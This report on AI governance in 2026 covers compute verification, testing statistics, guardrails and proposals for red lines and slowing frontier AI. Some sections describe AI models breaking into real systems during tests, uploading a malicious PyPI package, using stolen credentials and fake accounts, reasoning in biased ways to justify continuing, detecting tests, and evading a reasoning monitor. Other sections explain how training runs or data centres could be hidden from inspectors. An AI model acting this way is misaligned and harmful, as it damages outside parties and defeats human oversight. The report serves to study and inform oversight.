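- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check a chip's declared work from the electric current it draws. The measurements come from an Nvidia H200, a recent AI chip. A state with a whole data centre to hide would have both the means and the motive to disguise such a signal.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. A verifier could compare this record with the log, though the method does nothing to find undeclared sites.

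Chip accounting could expose a large training run disguised as ordinary business, and it is the only method here that directly measures the scale of AI development. Apart from the inspections, though, it mostly consists of designs and early experiments. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers substantially improve them.

### An example: ten small sites, one large training run

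Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare every training run above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A site has 100,000 chips, and each can do 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. The site then does 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

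Now suppose the developer spreads the same chips over several smaller sites.

| Sites | Chips at each site | Days for one site alone | Days for all sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 29 | 29 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 289 | 29 |
| 100 | 1,000 | about 2,890 | 29 |

An inspector who visits one of the ten sites after 29 days will find that it has done only a tenth of the computation that would require a declaration. If each of the ten inspectors assesses only their own site, none will report a violation, and the developer will have an undeclared frontier model. Inspectors therefore have to apply the threshold to the whole training run by adding up the computation done for it at every site.

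The table assumes that the distance between sites doesn't slow training. In practice, sites have to exchange updates to the model throughout training, and slow connections leave chips idle. If this halved the chips' useful speed, the ten sites would need 58 days, which is still quick enough to be worth trying. Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centres act as one, and warn that governments may therefore have to monitor fairly small sites.

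Because joint training requires exchanging updates, inspectors could also treat heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated sites as suspicious. Scher and Thiergart suggest going further and limiting the connection out of each small group of chips, for example 128, so that it is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the updates that joint training needs. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

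### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If they cut the requirement to a tenth, the run in the example would take 10^25 operations. A single site with 10,000 chips could finish it in 29 days, and the developer would not have to declare it. The treaty would still cover every run above 10^26 operations, but some models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover could be trained below that threshold.

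Governments could lower the threshold to 10^25, but they would then have to inspect more developers and smaller sites. After another tenfold improvement, 1,000 chips would be enough. Faster chips also make inspection harder because they fit the same computing power into less space.

There is also little agreement on where to start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and verification. Only four set a threshold for banning a training run outright, and those thresholds ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

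Baker and colleagues accept that no threshold can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think verification should concentrate on the newest and most capable models, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. This aim is more modest than permanent prevention, and more believable. On this view, a threshold gives governments time, but they have to keep revising it. If they want more time, they could restrict chip production or some algorithmic research, though either would have considerable drawbacks.

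### Could a country hide its data centres?

The most serious technical objection to verification is that inspectors can't inspect hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips. Such a site draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling units on a 1,000-chip site resemble those on a hotel or hospital, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container.

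The ten sites in the example are therefore right at the limit of what satellites can detect, and the hundred sites are well below it. That limit is uncertain because it rests largely on one open-source analysis, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the possibility of hiding data centres underwater, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable they would be.

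The usual reply is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore follow each new chip to a declared data centre.

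This works much better for future chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A tenth of those would be enough for the 29-day run in the example. The untraced chips probably belong to many owners, most with nothing to hide. But every year without a registry adds to the number that inspectors would have to find.

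### Trade secrets, cost and national security

Companies have good reason to guard their weights and training methods, and verification could expose them to theft. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that access to the most sensitive material carries the highest security risk, but that without it auditors can give no assurance about the model itself.

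Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. An AI company could likewise show its most sensitive files to a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This is a good answer when the company and the auditor are in the same legal system, but a much weaker one when the inspector works for a rival government, which no contract will deter. In that case, the argument depends on confidentiality technology that is not yet secure enough.

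Cost is a less fundamental problem, though it affects companies unequally. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only careful companies pay for audits, they will be at a disadvantage against less careful ones, which is an argument for auditing all of them. Technical monitoring may also require replacing insecure chips or fitting new devices to them. But Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, it might replace some of its sweeping export bans with narrower rules, and chip companies could sell more.

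Governments may object that a register of data centres would give an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. They also consider the location of chips much less sensitive than what runs on them. A harder problem is that a government has little reason to trust a monitoring feature that a rival's company built into the chip. Separate devices that both sides have inspected would help, but engineers still have to design and test them.

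All of this requires the United States and China to cooperate, and the US delegation in Delhi rejected global governance of AI. But on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, while keeping chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November they were moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel, as described in *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (Brookings, 2026).

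The same month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, drew on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could verify each other's commitments. Under the emergency channel, each government would decide what to report, and the other would have no way to check it.

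## Can tests and guardrails keep up with AI models?

An inspector with full access to a model still needs a good test. According to Digital Watch, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the ministerial panel on 20 February that governments could not keep thinking only about frameworks and guidelines. She wanted better testing tools within 12 months, because without them the companies that build and deploy AI have no practical way to give assurance. Developers and governments have since added tests and monitors, but events later in 2026 gave strong reasons to doubt that a good test result predicts how a frontier model will behave in use.

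### Ability and behaviour

Evaluators use ability tests to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or give expert laboratory advice about a pathogen. They use behaviour tests to find out what it does when it has a choice, for example whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would be the quickest way to finish a job.

"Capture the flag" is a common test of cybersecurity ability. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario, hides secret information (the "flag") on another machine, and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually switch off the model's cyber guardrails first to learn what it could do for someone who bypassed the guardrails.

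A behaviour test needs to give the model some incentive to misbehave. Anthropic now uses a deliberately faulty capture-the-flag task in which the model can get the flag only by going outside the limits of the exercise. A well-behaved model would give up and report that it couldn't get the flag.

Once a model can do something dangerous, safety depends on its behaviour and guardrails, which are harder to test than its abilities. Stephen Clare said at the press briefing that by 2025 several developers could no longer be sure their models lacked dangerous abilities in biology.

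The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why the tests could not settle whether a novice could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back, so a high score doesn't prove that a novice could succeed. The developers added safeguards anyway, which was sensible because an unnecessary safeguard does far less harm than a biological attack.

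### What a shared standard would fix

Two laboratories can test the same model for the same ability and get different results, because so much depends on the set-up. A shared standard would need to cover at least five things:

- Tasks: which abilities and behaviours to test, and with which problems. Some problems would have to stay secret so that developers could not train their models on them.
- Conditions: the tools, time, internet access and computing power that the model gets, the language of the test, and whether the guardrails are on.
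- Scoring: what counts as a failure, how many attempts the model gets, and who judges the result.
- Access: whether outside testers see only the public product or also a version without guardrails and the model's written reasoning.
- Reporting: what the developer must publish, including failed runs and any later changes to the model.

Test results depend partly on how much computing power a model can use. Bengio and colleagues report that models do better on hard problems when they have more of it to work through intermediate steps, so a tester with a small budget could miss an ability that a well-funded criminal would find. The language used in a test also matters, and AI companies made a pledge on multilingual evaluation at the summit.

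Reporting on AI risk management has made some progress. Mathias Cormann of the OECD told the panel that 25 organisations in nine countries had described how they manage AI risks, under a reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct. He called this the first comparable view of developers' practices across countries. The reports make companies' procedures easier to compare, but two companies can follow the same procedure and still use tests of very different quality.

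Researchers have agreed on what to work on, but not yet on the tests themselves. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities from more than 100 experts in 11 countries, calls for precise and repeatable measurements and for whatever outside auditors need to check them. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes the consensus as a living document. In Delhi, Teo said the priorities were out of date as soon as they were published and that a second edition should follow within months.

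### Teo's runway

Teo explained how a standard comes about with an example from her earlier work on Singapore's airport. The airport was expanding but had limited runways, and a new one would be expensive and take up scarce land. An Airbus A380, the largest passenger jet, leaves so much turbulence that the next aircraft has to wait longer before taking off. The gap has to be long enough to be safe without wasting runway time.

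Teo said a transport minister can't choose that gap arbitrarily. Researchers first have to understand the turbulence. Many tests and simulations must follow, for example to check whether a gap that is safe in clear weather is also safe in a tropical thunderstorm or, for other countries, a snowstorm. Finally, governments need compatible rules, because an airline that flies to many countries would struggle if each set its own safe distance. Teo wanted AI safety to develop in the same way, and saw the OECD, AI Safety Connect and IASEAI as places where countries could work on common standards.

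Her comparison is useful because it explains why a rule that looks good on paper may not work, and it treats the drawbacks of safety rules as something to measure and reduce. It also gives small countries a role, since Singapore can help set a rule for spacing aircraft without building them.

The comparison with aviation is weaker when it comes to the pace of change. An A380 stays much the same for decades, so researchers can study it for years and still produce a useful rule. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Measuring turbulence also doesn't change it, but researchers can no longer safely assume that AI models behave the same when they are being tested.

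### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose a developer runs a model through 300 trials of a behaviour test and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

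The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, a limit that is roughly three divided by the number of trials. If people use the model a million times a day, it could fail as many as 10,000 times. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Possible failures in a million daily uses |
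|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

Developers can run millions of trials when each is a short question whose answer software can mark, but this is much less practical for agents. In the capture-the-flag runs that Anthropic investigated in 2026, models worked for 10 to 34 hours each. At 10 hours a run, three million trials would take 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 years. Developers can run many copies at once, but they would still have to pay for all of that running time.

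The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the model recognises 270 of the 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 30 measure its ordinary behaviour. Thirty clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 9.5%, which raises the possible number of daily failures from 10,000 to 95,000. The developer doesn't know which 30 trials to count and will probably report the 1%.

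An average failure rate is a particularly poor guide to misuse, because people who want harmful help keep trying until something works, and may then share the method with others. Developers therefore also use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker and look for weaknesses. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't rule one out, since a team that finds nothing may just have had too little time or skill.

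### Why testing before release has become less reliable

The International AI Safety Report concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including India and China. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in one of its forewords that global risk management was still immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

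Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons why test results can mislead. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. They also increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, and then the score no longer measures what the tester intended. In either case, a developer could release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous ability.

A more familiar problem is that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The report calls this the "evaluation gap." Standard tests often overstate a model's practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. The gap is a reason to doubt scores that suggest a model is dangerous as well as scores that suggest it is safe.

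The report also concluded, from evidence published before December 2025, that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. In the incidents that Anthropic later described, models acted for hours without their operators knowing where the models were, but none of these incidents amounted to loss of control.

All this makes Clare's evidence dilemma worse. Tests are the main way to learn about a severe risk before it causes harm, so when they become less reliable, governments have to wait longer for good evidence or act on less of it. Bengio and colleagues, whose report makes no policy recommendations, warn that acting too early can lock in measures that don't work.

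A partial solution is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. Twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Many such plans take an "if-then" form, in which the company adds certain safeguards if a test finds a certain dangerous ability. But if the test misses the ability, the plan doesn't trigger those safeguards.

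A stricter rule would require safeguards unless tests can rule out a dangerous ability. Developers did roughly this for biological weapons in 2025. This rule works better when test results are uncertain, but it would restrict some harmless models unnecessarily. It would also still fail if a model performed badly in the test but well in use, because the developer would wrongly conclude that the ability was absent.

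### Filters, refusals and stop controls

Guardrails are meant to limit the harm when a model with a dangerous ability is already in use. In his report on the AI Safety Connect discussions, Sharma says that most current guardrails are filters that look for patterns. A separate program checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks anything that looks too dangerous. Developers can update a filter quickly without retraining the model. Making it stricter stops more people with bad intentions but also blocks more legitimate users, such as a nurse who asks about poisoning.

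Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model can take more of a conversation into account than a simple filter can, and the refusal doesn't depend on a separate program. But a trained tendency to refuse is less dependable than a fixed rule. Sharma reports that persistent users can still get past the safeguards of many models and that researchers are still working on refusal within the model itself. The International AI Safety Report found that attacks on safeguards had become more difficult but still sometimes worked. Safeguards are easier to remove from models that anyone can download, and the developer can't recall those models after release.

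Every guardrail has gaps, so developers combine several. Extra layers help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are independent, only one harmful request in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through.

AI agents also need stop controls, because they act on the world instead of just answering questions. Speakers in Delhi said a kill switch must cover the whole workflow, especially when an application combines several models and outside tools. For example, one agent at a company might choose suppliers, another write orders and a third send payments. If an employee notices a mistake and stops only the first agent, the other two will go on ordering and paying. A useful stop control has to detect the problem quickly, interrupt the work and send a stop signal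 to every agent and tool. It should also cancel jobs waiting to run and withdraw the agents' passwords.

The speakers wanted technical standards to define these controls and regulation to encourage companies to adopt them. This was one of the week's more practical proposals, since engineers can rehearse a shutdown and time it. It would be hardest to apply where the agents and tools belong to different companies, because all of them would have to recognise the same signal. A stop control also can't undo what an agent has already done.

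### Tests that reached real computers

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag tests. It found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth case, from January, that it had missed in the first review. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

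Anthropic analysed the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. By then, stopping the model would not have removed the package from those systems. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task, which suggests that agents also need a way to stop themselves.

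Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no sign of misalignment this severe. None of its tests had covered the kind of situation in which the models failed, a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain.

The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' written reasoning. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions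 unless the proof was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

In another experiment, researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning during the incident biased, meaning that it read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The experiments are fairly strong evidence that the configuration error was not the whole explanation. They also mean that testers can't rely on what a model says about whether it thinks it is in a test.

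### Are newer models better behaved?

Anthropic built a simulated version of the incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused the improvement.

The newer models, however, took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back on the real internet, in which case the 30% figure overstates how often they would fail there. But Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems, so a newer model could make the same mistake. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, but even a failure rate several times lower than 30% would be alarming.

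In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether the reason was better training or awareness of being in a test. Both explanations could be true, but the difference matters because better training should also help in real use, whereas good behaviour that depends on noticing a test may disappear outside it.

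OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in a test's data or tools can give it away, so testers have to make their simulations more realistic as models improve.

### Would guardrails have caught the incidents?

Cyber guardrails were off during Anthropic's tests, so the incidents don't prove that the guardrails on its public products fail. Anthropic later checked how several of its guardrails and monitors would have handled them:

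| Guardrail or monitor | Result on the three incidents studied in depth |
|---|---|
| Live monitors that block actions | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Cyber filters from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters for Claude's autonomous coding mode | Would have blocked two |
| Monitors that review written reasoning afterwards | Caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident |

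These results are encouraging, but Anthropic was checking its own products against incidents it already knew about, and the next one may look different. The miss is also more troubling than one failure in three suggests, because it was the most serious case. Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated and the harm as not real. The model and its monitor shared a weakness, which can make layers of protection fail together.

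Evidence from outside the companies is less encouraging. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many techniques for using one AI model to monitor another are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. Developers increasingly use these monitors to check a model's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. A monitor that spots a mistake or an unauthorised action can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person.

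In May 2026 the institute warned that such oversight would probably become harder without effective countermeasures. Then, while testing frontier models before release, it tracked the conditions that monitoring depends on. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these conditions were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that this matters more because developers still can't guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

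This is the strongest evidence against the hope in Delhi that safeguards could improve alongside more capable models. A government institute that sells no models took measurements over several months and found that monitoring was getting harder. Anthropic's live monitors suggest that particular guardrails can still improve, but they would have to improve faster than monitoring gets harder.

### Keeping a dangerous test contained

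The incidents also showed that making tests more realistic can make them less safe. UK AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the agents acted against real people, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes the institute then made: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of their design. By 1 October, the institute had resumed most of its testing.

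Anthropic's case was different because its models should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the two cases separately for this reason. The company's tests had relied on a partner's set-up, and it now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber guardrails. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but in the British tests it would have removed something the testers wanted to measure.

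Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, and probably easier for the model to recognise as a test. Testers could build a convincing copy of part of the internet, but this costs more and the copy has to fool increasingly capable models. Or they could allow limited access to the real internet under live monitoring and accept some risk to outsiders who never agreed to take part. A shared standard would have to specify how much of that risk is acceptable and who must be told when something goes wrong.

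Anthropic's researchers say that building tests representative of how a model behaves in use is still an open problem. The company gives this as one reason for wanting to pace frontier AI development, so that safety research has time to catch up.

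## Did anyone propose banning or slowing frontier AI?

Yes, both ideas came up at side events. At a workshop on 18 February, officials and campaigners discussed which AI uses and behaviours governments should prohibit. Two days later, Jaan Tallinn defended a ban on superintelligence in front of ministers. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies supported slower development, though the plan they endorsed was not a ban.

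### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The workshop, "Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks", built on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The petition mentions engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and the loss of meaningful human control, but it does not draft any red lines, which probably made it easier to sign.

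The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), says that more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed. The signatories include ten Nobel laureates, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Their signatures do not bind their employers. Bengio and Yao had already called for red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

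The organisers suggested working towards a treaty gradually. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, some countries would draft red lines, scientists would publish standards for checking them, and global forums would endorse them before anyone negotiated a binding text.

AI Safety Connect wanted participants in Delhi to identify where red lines were already forming and where countries agreed. Three of the nine listed speakers worked for The Future Society or the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), two of the petition's three organisers. The list included nobody from a frontier company or the US or Chinese government, so it largely left out the people who would have to accept a red line.

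Two other meetings discussed red lines the same day. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held a panel on enforcing them at Bharat Mandapam, according to IT for Change's *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines*. Across the city, more than 40 civil society groups, researchers and policy specialists, mostly from the Global South, discussed whether red lines were enough. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* reports that they also wanted "baselines", conditions on labour, competition, public purchasing and the environment that all AI development would have to meet.

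By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted. On The Future Society's list of opportunities, the last meeting before the deadline is the G20 summit in the United States on 14 and 15 December.

### Red lines and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which somebody has to act. Under an if-then plan, a company can still release a model that reaches a threshold once it adds safeguards. A red line is a prohibition that applies even with extra safeguards.

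In practice, a red line often needs a threshold. For example, an inspector cannot apply the red line "Do not help people make biological weapons" until somebody decides how much help counts as a violation.

Red lines are especially hard to draw for loss of control. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a closed session in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines. Some wanted to ban AI systems from updating their own weights in real time. But participants noted that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary.

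### One red line, from wording to enforcement

Weapons are an easier case because treaties already prohibit biological and chemical ones. One red line discussed in London would forbid AI systems from giving information that can help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Future Society notes that the session's proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

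The current wording is too broad, because even a good chemistry textbook can assist a malicious actor. An inspector could apply a more specific rule, such as one that bars developers from releasing a model that raises a novice's chance of completing a standard laboratory task by more than ten percentage points, compared with using the internet alone. The task would have to be a harmless substitute for weapons work, with similar steps.

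The test would be an uplift study, which compares people working alone with people using the model. Participants in London suggested such studies for measuring manipulation, but the method suits weapons too. Suppose testers recruit 200 novices and assign half of them to use the model. Ten of the 100 without it succeed, and 25 of the 100 with it. The measured uplift is 15 points, and its standard error is:

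√(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100) ≈ 0.053

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 15 ± 10 points, or 5 to 25. That range includes the limit of ten, so the study can't show whether the model is over the red line. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 12 to 18, and the model would clearly be over the line. But a laboratory study with 2,000 volunteers would be slow and expensive, and the developer might have a new model before it ended.

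The rule therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must prove that uplift is below ten points, a model with no measured uplift would pass in the smaller study, because its interval reaches only about eight points, but a model with a measured uplift of five points would fail, because its interval reaches about 14. This puts a developer whose model may be under the limit at a real disadvantage, but that seems reasonable for a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people.

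Participants discussed an enforcement system in which governments set safety requirements and license independent organisations to check models against them. A company that failed the checks could lose its licence to operate. Some also wanted courts to interpret existing weapons treaties as covering AI, because a newly negotiated treaty might be weaker. That would save time, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate of its own, so a court ruling would create a prohibition with no one to check compliance. Licensing would work only in countries that adopted it, and a developer elsewhere could still publish a model for anyone to download.

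Governments can also pressure companies to abandon their own red lines. About a week after the summit, the US government cut ties with Anthropic and designated it a national security risk, according to Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026). Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### Tallinn's case for prohibition

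At the ministerial panel on 20 February, Eileen Donahoe asked Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, about a statement the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tallinn said more than 130,000 people had signed it, many times more than had signed the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

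Tallinn told the panel that he worried less about how people use AI than about what happens inside the leading companies, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He said those companies are in a "cutthroat race" to build something smarter than themselves, and that none can quit on its own. The day before, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to link hands with each other in a group photograph with Narendra Modi. Tallinn took this as a sign of how bad relations were.

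He thought the United States hesitated to interfere with AI because it relies on it for economic and competitive power, while the rest of the world didn't step in because it didn't understand the danger. But he thought other countries together had enough people and economic weight to force a change if they wanted one.

Donahoe suggested that investors might help. Tallinn, an early investor in the leading AI companies, said investors no longer had much influence because these companies had grown too big for private investors to sway and would soon sell shares to the public. If one buyer refused the shares, he said, another would take them. He said investors could have made a difference five or ten years earlier.

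Donahoe had also asked what an effective prohibition would look like in practice. Tallinn mainly explained why he thought one was feasible. He said a $10 billion project is very hard to carry out, and impossible if it is illegal, so the huge sums going into AI make it easier to govern. This argument is persuasive for private companies, which need banks, chip suppliers and thousands of staff. It is much less persuasive for a government funding a secret project, and it will weaken as training gets cheaper.

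A working ban would need a way to recognise a superintelligence project before it succeeds, and someone to decide when scientists agree and the public has consented, but he specified neither. Apart from a slowdown, his one practical request for the coming year was transparency, so that more people would know what the heads of AI companies know.

### Cormann's kind of pause

Earlier in the same discussion, Mathias Cormann of the OECD had said that "occasionally we should slow down" and sometimes stop to test, monitor, audit and share information. His reason was that even the most powerful AI tools will struggle to gain wide use if the public doesn't trust them. Unlike Tallinn, he wanted developers to take time over particular systems and then carry on.

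Cormann's position fits Nicolas Miailhe's message at the press briefing that safety and innovation do not compete. A company can earn back the cost of pausing to fix an unreliable product. But Tallinn was asking companies and governments to give up, perhaps for many years, the technology they are competing to build. The case for that has to rest on how likely and how bad a loss of control would be.

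### How company leaders came to favour slowing down

Events in the summer of 2026 made Tallinn's request look less eccentric. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI company employees circulated a letter about preparing to "pace the frontier". When asked in August whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, Altman rejected the word but said there was a need to pace AI as models became more capable (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI went further, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

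Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman*.

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's departure, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

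1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes posts from three rivals who backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would take in outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that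 year because it had too much safety work to do. This supports part of Tallinn's point about investors, since Altman evidently thought a private company could more easily put safety first.

None of these statements endorses the prohibition Tallinn defended. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pace frontier development more generally. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The proposal closest to Tallinn's came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the US government to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

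Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, which is close to the red line discussed in London. He expected shared testing before release to be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI to be harder still.

### The objections

The oldest objection to a pause is that it helps whoever ignores it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued in September that American restraint would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further.

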